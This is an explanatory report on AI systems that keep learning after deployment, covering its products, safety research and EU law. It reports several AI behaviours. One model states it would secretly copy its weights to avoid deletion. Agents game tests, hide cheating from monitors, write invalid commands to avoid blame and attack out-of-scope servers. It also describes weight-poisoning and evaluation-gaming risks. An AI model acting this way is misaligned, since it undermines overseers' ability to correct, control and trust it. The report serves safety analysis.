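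Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests once they could remember things such as workarounds for particular file types. A sixfold increase is possible only if the agents were completing less than about 17% of the tasks before. A few practical notes can therefore greatly help an agent that keeps running into the same problem, but an agent that already did well would have much less to gain.

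| Product | What changes | Who shares the lessons | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Weights | All users | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Weights | All users | As often as every 5 hours |
| Prime Intellect Lab | An adapter's weights | One customer | When the customer retrains |
| ChatGPT's dreaming | Stored text | One user | In the background |
| Claude's dreaming | Stored text | One customer's agents | On a schedule |

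### Why companies want products that learn

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some form of continual learning. It presents reduced maintenance as their strongest argument. When an agent fails, somebody usually rewrites its instructions and closes the complaint, but the same kind of mistake later returns. A system that turned each failure into a lasting correction, and checked that the correction broke nothing else, would save much of that labour.

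Repeated instruction also costs money. Suppose an assistant reads 50,000 tokens of contracts and procedures at the start of each session, and a firm runs 200 sessions a day. The firm pays to process 10 million tokens daily, nearly all of them the same as the day before. Baseten (2026), which has a commercial interest in specialised models, also points out that the memory a model uses to keep track of its input grows in proportion to the input's length and can exceed the size of the model itself. Storing the lessons in the weights would avoid both the repeated processing and the extra memory use.

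A specialised model can also be much cheaper to run. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts the average cost of a programming task at $0.44 with a fast setting of Composer 2.5. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost $4.14, about nine times as much. The comparison doesn't show how much of the saving comes from learning from users, since Cursor also trains Composer extensively on simulated tasks.

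Investors are more interested in competition. Intel Capital, which backs Prime Intellect, calls control of the training loop a "compounding moat", meaning an advantage that grows with use. Flybridge's *The Continual Learning Opportunity* advises founders to ask whether they generate data that a competitor could not replicate. This reasoning is similar to Patel's prediction that the best model will attract the most useful feedback. Cursor's published gains of 2% to 3% are far from proof of it, but a rival without millions of programmers as users can't run the same experiment.

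Learning from use may also make it harder for customers to leave. An assistant that has spent a year learning a firm's habits is more useful than a more capable one that has to start again. Customers can take the assistant's notes with them but not an adapter, which only works with the base model it was trained on. That also makes an adapter less attractive to buy, because a better base model may appear within months and the customer will have to repeat the training.

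A product that learned from whether customers came back might learn to flatter them, because the behaviour that keeps customers is not always good for them. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who compares personalised learning with social media feeds. He would rather companies did not offer it to the public under their current incentives.

Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab is pursuing a more distant product. According to Sequoia Capital, it aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts. A human brain uses about that much power, while a single high-end AI chip draws hundreds of watts. The founders also reject synthetic data as "a big mistake", so they are not planning to train skills in advance in simulated workplaces.

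### What holds companies back

Forgetting is easier to manage in a product that does one thing. Cursor can test for it because Composer only has to be good at programming. A general assistant has so many abilities that a company might not discover that an update has damaged one of them until a customer complains.

Hostile users are another danger. Sean Goedecke, who writes about software engineering, compares "weights injection" with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Prompt injection works only if the model has useful access at that moment. If an attacker could plant a hidden behaviour in the weights, it could stay dormant until somebody gave the model access to a payment system. One person has little influence on a large batch, but an attacker can use many accounts, and a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances might pass every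 test. A false entry in a model's written memory is also dangerous, but the customer can find and delete it.

Users also have less control over their private data once it has been trained into a model's weights. A ChatGPT user can correct the stored summary, but nobody can find and remove one programmer's contribution to Composer's weights. Giving each firm its own adapter keeps its secrets from reaching other firms, but it also prevents firms from benefiting from each other's experience.

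Keeping a separate model for every customer is expensive. Each copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes, so 10,000 customers would need 160 terabytes. Adapters 1% of the model's size would need only 1.6 terabytes in total, and a chip could still process requests from many customers together. This lets Prime Intellect charge by the token instead of renting whole machines to each customer.

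Finally, a company has to retest whatever it changes. A five-hour cycle allows up to 33 versions a week, far too many for people to examine closely, so Cursor has to rely mainly on automatic tests. Gradient Flow expects firms to adopt stored memories and revised instructions first, because people can inspect and reverse them. It expects weight updates to start in high-volume work with clear feedback, which describes Cursor's business.

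### Frontier models in December 2026

No frontier laboratory is known to update the weights of its main public model continuously from use. Early in 2026, Lawfare, Transformer and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* all reported that frontier models lacked this ability. The features that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced since then change stored text rather than the model's weights.

Grok is the least certain case. *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, from the Tesla accessories shop Basenor, reports that the model, released as a public beta in February 2026, improved every week from real-world usage. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle of deploying, collecting and learning. Neither account establishes that users' data changed the model's weights. New instructions, better software or ordinary retraining could also explain weekly improvements.

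Whether Cursor's Composer counts as learning on the job depends partly on definitions, because it learns in batches every few hours, which is frequent but not continuous. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that it had become part of SpaceX, which also develops Grok. SpaceX therefore owns both a frontier model and a working system for updating weights from use, although nothing public shows that it has applied the system to Grok.

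The evidence that a product's weights don't change with use is strongest for Claude, because Anthropic tells customers that each model identifier's weights stay fixed. For chat products in general, users can't distinguish a nightly change to the weights from a change to the model's instructions. A company that had made continual learning work would have good commercial reasons to advertise it, so the lack of such advertising is some evidence that these products don't use it. It is much weaker evidence about what happens inside the laboratories, where a company could let a model learn from staff while engineers watched for damage, and sell only frozen copies.

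## What safety practice and law assume about fixed weights

A company that sells only frozen copies of its models gets a safety benefit that it probably didn't plan. Developers freeze weights mainly for practical reasons: updates cause forgetting, and thousands of users can share one copy cheaply. But several safeguards now depend on the weights staying as they are:

- Testing before release: evaluators examine the same weights that customers later use.
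- Removing dangerous knowledge: if a developer leaves certain texts out of the training data, the model has no later chance to absorb them permanently.
- Forgetting after a session: a user who talks a model into something harmful affects only that conversation.
- Finishing with safety training: developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, and nothing the model does afterwards overwrites the lesson.

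### CodeBot after six months

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford invented a programming assistant called CodeBot to show how such safeguards could fail. In Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), CodeBot passes its tests before release. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions.

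After six months, the evaluators' report no longer describes the current model. Testing again helps only if it keeps pace with the updates, which is hard if the developer releases them as often as Cursor does. CodeBot might also learn to recognise testers by their formal, systematic questions and be more careful with them than with ordinary users. If it keeps learning during the tests, it may get better at passing them without becoming any safer.

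Some of CodeBot's users are security researchers, who have legitimate reasons to discuss ways of breaking into software. CodeBot learns from them, so it could pick up knowledge that its developer had left out of its training, without anyone intending it. A frozen model could use the same material only while the material was in its context.

Learning on the job can also weaken refusals. When CodeBot turns down a request, some programmers reply that they need the code for a security test, and many of them are telling the truth. If training rewards whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns to give in to this reply. Even if 2 of every 100 users who push back are criminals seeking malware, training would record 100 good results, because the criminals are also satisfied when they get the code. Ordinary training can weaken refusals too, because nothing in the network separates the weights that hold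 safety training from those that hold programming skill, and researchers have measured such losses.

If the developer then discovers a harmful habit in the weights, it can't delete the habit the way it could delete a note. It might have to go back to an earlier version and lose everything CodeBot had learned since.

Oxford AIGI suggests several remedies, such as limits on how far a model may drift from its tested version, logs of what it has learned, and separate parts for safe behaviour and for new lessons. Another is to check the model's internal structures. Interpretability researchers try to work out which structures produce a behaviour. If they found 50 that produce refusals, for example, software could check all 50 after every update and might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. No such check exists yet, and current methods assume the model doesn't change while researchers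 study it.

### The advantage of coming last

Subramani, Arike and colleagues give a more general explanation in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of their 2026 sequence on language-model agents. They argue that safety measures have so far had a "last-mover advantage", because no further training follows them. If a model keeps learning at work, that work becomes the final stage of training, which rewards doing the job well. People change in similar ways. Lawyers who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. *OpenClaw-RL* may provide an early example in AI, since its model learned to help a simulated student avoid detection by producing homework that didn't look machine-written.

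An attacker would also find it easier to teach a learning model something dangerous. When a company lets customers fine-tune a model, it can screen all the training examples together. A learning model might receive the same examples one at a time over several weeks, each looking harmless by itself.

How dangerous this is depends on three properties of the updates, all of which are matters of degree.

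| Property | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| How far the model can change | Bounded: it stays close to the tested version | Unbounded: it can drift any distance |
| Whether people can read the lessons | Notes in plain language | Changes to weights that nobody can interpret |
| Who receives the lessons | One copy | Many copies |

Claude's dreaming produces readable notes that are shared among one customer's agents. Composer's updates are much harder to interpret and reach every user, although Cursor's tests limit the damage somewhat. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a danger of sharing, citing the researcher Alex Mallen's argument that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread between copies, because a copy that has it also has a reason to pass it on.

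Frozen weights are now a weaker guarantee that an agent will behave as it did in testing, because agents keep memories. An agent with a year of notes may behave differently from the copy without notes that evaluators tested. Evaluators could write artificial notes for it, but it is hard to imitate months of real events in which each led to the next. Notes are still safer than weights overall because people can read them, but they are riskier in one respect. An agent could copy its files to another computer and start a new agent with the same aims, without stealing any weights.

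Learning could also make oversight easier. Notes would let a monitor see what an agent knows as well as what it is doing. An honest agent that remembered its past actions could also explain them better. One reader of the post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember might reveal its values more reliably than what it says. These are arguments for readable notes, which don't require changing the weights. Updating the weights would allow faster correction, since a developer could retrain a model within a day of seeing it misbehave instead of waiting for the next release. But the correction would have to keep up with everything else the model was learning, and it is unclear whether methods that teach skills well during use would teach good behaviour equally well.

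### Testing how a system changes

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose testing the path a system takes as it learns. They include systems that learn only through their context or notes. In their notation, a system that has reached turn t of session s is in a state z, which covers its weights, its memories and the conversation so far. It draws its reply to an input x from the distribution

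p(· | z_{s,t}, x)

One set of tests is enough for a frozen system without memory because its state, z, never changes, whereas a learning system can answer the same question differently next month. The state is too large to examine directly, so evaluators would track a much shorter behavioural profile of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse).

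Applied to CodeBot, the proposal would work roughly like this:

1. Evaluators make many copies and give each one different simulated users, including honest programmers, security researchers and attackers.
2. The copies work through months of simulated sessions and learn from them in their usual way.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch learning off, test each copy's abilities and refusals, and switch it on again.
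4. The evaluators use these records to train a monitor, a program that predicts how a copy's behaviour will change from its current state and the work it is about to do.
5. After release, the monitor follows the real copies and raises an alarm if one is heading for trouble or becoming hard to predict.

Switching learning off during the tests stops CodeBot from learning to pass them, although it might still notice that its users are simulated. The tests would also be expensive. With 200 copies, six simulated months and weekly tests, the evaluators would have to run 200 × 26 = 5,200 rounds of tests instead of one. If none of the copies turned harmful, the true share that do could still be about 1.5%, since

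0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 100,000 customers each had their own copy, up to 1,500 of those copies could be harmful, even if the simulated users were perfectly realistic.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two deeper obstacles. One is chaos, the sensitivity to small differences that limits weather forecasts. If the difference between two nearly identical copies doubled every week, it would be about 67 million times larger after six months, and no monitor could measure the starting state precisely enough to predict the result. The other is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, known as attractors. A copy pushed into a harmful pattern might stay there long after the push ended. Even if two hundred copies all settle into a good pattern, a bad one may still exist, and attackers would look for it.

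Nobody knows whether real learning systems behave like this. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments of its own, but it does recommend designing systems that are easier to predict. Developers could limit how much experience a system accumulates, pause or reverse its learning when the monitor loses track, or choose update rules that make differences shrink. As a simple illustration of a shrinking rule, suppose that each update moves CodeBot's behaviour by at most d, but also removes a tenth of the distance D that it has already moved from the tested version:

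D_new ≤ 0.9D + d

If D starts at zero, it can never exceed 10d, whereas without the pull back to the tested version, 1,000 updates could move CodeBot by 1,000d. But the pull also weakens useful lessons, so CodeBot would be more predictable but would forget some of what it learned.

### When a learning model counts as a new one

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both identify the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that this works less well if a model can gain abilities after release. He also gives an example of how legal responsibility could become unclear. In it, a developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate by race, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually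 teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but had no way of noticing it, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after its first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider's model could therefore learn from its users for years without legally becoming a new model.

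Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. A company that signs the code runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses and justifies, such as after a certain time or amount of training. It must also review its safety procedures at least once a year, and sooner if a model's capabilities or tendencies change materially. Oxford AIGI argues that the AI Act assumes a clear line between development and deployment, but these rules already extend well past release. Their weakness is that the provider largely decides how much a model may change before the next test.

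A customer who changes a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the change is significant. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a threshold of one-third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model that took 10²⁷ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁶. A firm that spent 10²¹ operations a day on updates would reach it in

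3.3 × 10²⁶ / 10²¹ = 330,000 days

or about 900 years, even if all the updates counted together. Computation is a poor measure of this kind of change, because a small amount of training can alter a model's behaviour a great deal. The guidelines offer a partial answer, which is that control over the weights is an important factor in deciding who made the change. If CodeBot runs on its developer's computers, the developer may remain responsible for what customers teach it. The guidelines are not binding, however, and they don't cover liability, so they would not settle the insurance case.

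The rules for high-risk systems are closer to approving a finished product. A provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must do so again after a "substantial modification". Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes to a system that goes on learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

This exception may be very hard to use. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) said they knew of no technique for calculating in advance how much a given amount of training would change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon. A provider could instead promise certain results. For example, the maker of a hiring tool might commit to keeping its accuracy within two percentage points for every group of applicants,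 test every update, and discard any that failed. But this would cover only the faults the maker had thought to test for, and regulators might not accept it as determining the changes in advance.

Learning in one system can also invalidate the tests of another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how closely to monitor them afterwards. The maker of the first system retrains it on data from newer patients, as planned and approved, and it becomes more accurate. But the same rating now means something slightly different, so the second system, though unchanged, may miss patients who are getting worse.

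In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. An amendment in July postponed the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment kept an exemption for research and development before a model reaches the market. A company that let a model learn only inside its own laboratory might therefore fall outside the Act, at least until it used the model for work essential to its products.

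### Keeping AI safe by not letting it learn

In February 2026, Dario Amodei suggested to the columnist Ross Douthat that people could perhaps make AI systems safe "by not having them do continual learning". He said that Anthropic's agents have fixed weights, so their alignment stays constant however many situations they meet, which had made the problem easier. Continual learning would bring new alignment problems, he said, and he wasn't convinced that AI needed it. He was sceptical about an international agreement to avoid it but thought one might be possible, saying the idea "doesn't seem dead on arrival".

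Inspectors could check part of such an agreement quite easily by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and comparing it with a new one a month later. They would also need to confirm that the company was using the file they had checked and had not added an adapter. Updating an adapter takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, so inspectors could not rely on spotting unusual activity at a data centre. For designs such as Hope and Titans, in which some parts change during use, the agreement would have to define which numbers count as weights.

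The agreement would also need a minimum interval between releases, or a company could retrain its model every night and call each version a new product. It would have to specify whether agents may keep notes. It would probably allow them, and agents could then still learn a great deal about a particular institution. The ban would not stop frozen models from breaking into networks either, so at best it would preserve the safeguards that depend on fixed weights.

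Competition is a more serious problem than verification. Early in 2026, Amodei also told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two, and he called the commercial pressure on the company "incredible". If a company that worries about the technology is developing it anyway, others are unlikely to hold back without a binding rule. Even a rule for large companies would not bind people who download an open model and train it themselves.

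How long a ban would last depends on how useful learning on the job turns out to be. If Amodei is right that broad training and long contexts provide most of the benefit, companies would give up little by complying. If Patel is right, a company that broke the ban could sell something close to an employee while rivals that complied sold only tools, and few governments would want their own companies to be at that disadvantage.

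A narrower rule might last longer. It could allow notes and occasional, tested updates to the weights, but forbid companies from releasing models whose weights change without limit in ways nobody can interpret. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a plausible outcome in which companies keep such models for their own research and regularly release frozen, tested snapshots. Customers would then keep most of the protection that fixed weights provide, but the company's own staff, who would be working with the most capable version, would not.

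## Experiments on whether safe behaviour survives continued learning

CodeBot is an invented example, but researchers have measured similar changes in real systems. In the best-known case, the share of harmful requests that a coding agent refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it learned from its work, even though its weights hadn't changed.

### The misevolution study

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for learning that makes an agent less safe even though nobody attacks it or deliberately feeds it bad examples. The paper examined four things an agent can change: its model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the steps by which the software calls the model and combines its answers).

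The fall in refusals comes from an experiment on an agent's memory. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open Chinese model with 480 billion weights. It worked through a standard set of software bugs three times and condensed its attempts into written strategies. Shao and colleagues then asked it for malicious programs. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time when its memory was empty and 20.6% of the time when the strategies were in its context. In another quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

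It isn't clear why notes about ordinary bug-fixing should weaken refusals. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience, and the refusal rate recovered to 66.9% when they told the agent to treat its memories only as references. But they compared the notes with an empty memory, so any long text about programming might have had some of the same effect.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) dealt with that problem by comparing biased notes with neutral ones. The biased notes recorded a trait of the user, such as impatience or care with money, and the agent then did a task where the trait was irrelevant. Across eight models, agents with biased notes chose worse settings for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for agents with neutral notes. In the same way, an invoicing assistant with a note that the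 client hates waste might pick the cheapest courier for a legal document.

For three of its four channels, the misevolution study compared agents before and after a change. The table gives the share of test requests that each system refused or answered safely.

| What changed | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
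| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In the weights experiment, a model with 7 billion weights invented coding problems and trained on its attempts to solve them. The problems contained nothing openly harmful, yet similar models gradually became less safe over 200 training steps. Another agent, which trained on its own failures at using a computer, stopped avoiding phishing sites.

In the workflow experiment, the model stayed the same while software tried 20 revisions of the steps around it. The winning version generated three answers and combined them. This helps with programming, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which is often the most dangerous one when the request is harmful.

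In the tool tests, the best of six models refused only 7% of downloaded programs that contained hidden malicious code. This rose to 69% with a prompt to check for safety first. These results are alarming, but they are weaker evidence about learning because there was no comparison with the agents' earlier behaviour, and they may have been careless from the start.

Memory can also change an agent suddenly. Shao and colleagues gave a customer-service agent ten test requests after every ten rounds of work. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when it deteriorated sharply. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The experiment involved only one simulated agent, but a developer that tested only once a month could easily miss such a change.

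### Lessons that spread too far

One proposed mechanism for such changes is that a model learns something narrow and generalises it badly. Researchers have observed this many times. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites two earlier examples. Training on insecure code made models give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and training on outdated bird names made them behave in other ways as if they were in the 19th century. Harmful generalisation of this kind is called emergent misalignment. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) explains it as the model picking up a character that affects everything it does but leaves its abilities intact.

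If that is right, developers might be able to block the bad persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to this persona and removed the pattern during training. This kept misaligned answers at 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without the intervention.

An easier remedy is to stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that broad misalignment appears late in training, after the model has nearly mastered the narrow task. Stopping before then avoided the misalignment and kept 93% of the task performance on average. But a model that learns from work every day has no natural stopping point, because it keeps practising tasks it has already mastered. The paper also found more misalignment in larger models, so results from small ones may understate the problem.

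The effect varies in strength. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of good behaviour and found much smaller changes after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks than after training to imitate examples. This is mildly good news for products like Composer, which learn by reinforcement, provided the rewards are sound.

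### Rewards that favour bad conduct

A job may also reward dishonesty directly, as the refund case did. One example from a real product is Composer's habit of writing invalid commands to avoid blame. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that tasks lasting for weeks may push a model towards optimising only for the final result, but this is still conjecture.

Researchers disagree about how far such habits spread. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic found in 2025 that a model trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tasks also committed sabotage and faked good behaviour in other tests. The UK AI Security Institute then tried to reproduce this with open models of up to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to cheat, but only some became misaligned more broadly. In *Shallow Beliefs*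 (2026), researchers first trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating of this kind as compatible with good values. This did not stop misalignment from spreading once the model learned to cheat.

### Repeating the safety training

A developer could try to repair the damage before it builds up. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a hypothetical company that gives its model a little character training, which teaches a consistent set of values, each day before redeploying it. The post cites "Jackson et al. (2026)" for a similar protocol. This is apparently Cursor's work on Composer, but Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle without character training. The daily routine is therefore a proposal, and the evidence for it comes from related experiments.

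The most encouraging result is in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). Researchers trained several models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, which raised the success rate of jailbreaks from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When they mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the rate returned to about 2%. Those examples made up less than 5% of the total:

3,000 / 63,000 ≈ 4.8%

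Nothing in the chemistry samples rewarded unsafe answers, so this was ordinary forgetting, and a small reminder was enough. Character training held up much worse when later training rewarded the opposite behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution, with rules such as avoiding harm and never cheating on a test. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests phrased as maths problems.

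After 60 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, while a copy without character training gave them to 82%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the rise in harmful answers, but the rate still reached 65%.

The model retained its rules, but before 92% of its harmful answers, it wrote that they didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The copy without character training did so only 34% of the time. Reminding the model of its constitution did not restore its refusals.

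Khursheed and colleagues got a similar result with programming tasks that could be solved by cheating. Questions about the constitution made up about a quarter of the training, but the model cheated just as much as it did without them. Part of its character survived on written tasks unlike the ones in training, where it cheated about half as often as the copy without character training.

These rewards were deliberately extreme. Half of the requests in each batch used the maths disguise, and every programming task could be cheated on. A real workplace would probably reward bad conduct less often, and a larger share of safety training might then be enough to preserve safe behaviour. In the much simpler simulations of *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), once learners were rewarded only for finishing the task, they abandoned good conduct almost completely within five exposures to each situation,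 unless they kept replaying all their old examples.

Further training meant to correct misbehaviour may also hide it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave bad answers to standard questions only 0.1% of the time, but it still misbehaved on two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding examples. A company that retrained its model every night could have the same problem even if the model passed the company's tests each time.

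### New facts and revised goals

Learning a fact could change a model's behaviour, even without any reward for behaving differently. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* (Juggins, 2026) tested this with an invented report from 2027 which concluded that some advanced AI agents are moral persons. Juggins generated 6,903 documents that treated the report as real and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights.

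The model came to treat the report as true. When it was asked about an AI that had stolen bitcoin from its user because the AI was unpaid, 38% of its answers sided with the AI, up from almost none. Putting a summary of the report in the original model's context had an even larger effect.

Juggins then had another AI question the model in seven scenarios, with five conversations each. In an interview about AI welfare, the model declared itself a moral person, although the report covered only 11 other systems. In one conversation, it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. It still said that disabling its own shutdown would be wrong.

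In five workplace scenarios, including one where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the model behaved much like the original. Broken tool use spoiled the remaining scenario. Juggins suspects that the model often failed to connect the report with situations that didn't mention it. Five conversations are also too few to rule much out, since a behaviour that never appeared in them could still occur about 45% of the time.

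An older paper, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), found the opposite problem, that models sometimes apply a new fact in contexts where it doesn't belong. Developers therefore can't assume that a harmless fact will have only harmless effects, or that a dangerous one will change a model's behaviour everywhere.

Juggins chose what the model would learn. A more worrying possibility is that an agent revises its goals by reflecting on them and then remembers the result. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this reflective goal-formation. An agent told to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where it can't be both, and may decide that one goal outranks the other. It may also replace many values with one simple principle, as some people do when they become utilitarians. If it remembered such a conclusion, it could act on it for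 months.

This mechanism is plausible, but so far only arguments support it. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* lists the basic experiment among projects for others. Researchers would train a model to pursue different goals in different settings, then put it in a situation where those goals conflict and see how it resolves the conflict.

The spread of values through shared memory is also mostly conjecture, although there is evidence of a slower, indirect form. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts online that bring out the same persona in other chats. Those personas relied on people to spread the prompts, but if agents shared a memory, one agent's conclusion could reach the others directly, as the false contact list did in AI Village. However, that list was a factual error, and an agent may be less ready to adopt another agent's goal than to accept its list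 of contacts.

### Whether the drift leads towards power

Most of the changes in these experiments make an agent less reliable. An agent that gives away refunds or picks the wrong courier is a nuisance to its owner but gains nothing for itself. An agent that stops refusing harmful requests is more dangerous, but mainly because it is more useful to criminals.

A few results concern what an AI might do of its own accord. The clearest example is Qwen's willingness to copy itself, though it expressed this only in words. In a test by Khursheed and colleagues, every model harmed the company it worked for more often after training that rewarded answers to harmful requests. Anthropic also saw sabotage in 2025, but the institute reproduced it inconsistently. Cheating could matter even without a desire for power, because METR thought that agents might start a rogue deployment simply to finish more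 tasks.

There is less sign that drift makes models more capable of taking power. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiments, scores on science questions and instruction following stayed level or fell slightly. The one worrying exception is concealment, because after learning to cheat, the character-trained models cheated on tasks where they were harder for monitoring software to catch.

Drift could even make a takeover harder. Copies that learned separately in different jobs might develop different goals, and an agent whose goals kept changing would struggle to follow a plan for months. Sharing memories or weight updates would partly remove this obstacle.

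Recent incidents show that a frontier model can break rules it knows without having drifted during use. Khursheed and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face even though the agents had noted in their reasoning that this was out of scope. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training before release may have worked against the models' character. If so, learning on the job could make an existing fault worse.

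Experiments this short make it hard to estimate how much worse safety would get. The misevolution study followed its agents for at most 200 training steps or 100 simulated conversations, and Khursheed and colleagues stopped after 120 steps. Composer can go through more than 800 updates in six months. Irregular warned that an agent could retrain its own model during routine maintenance, and such an agent might include no safety examples in the training.
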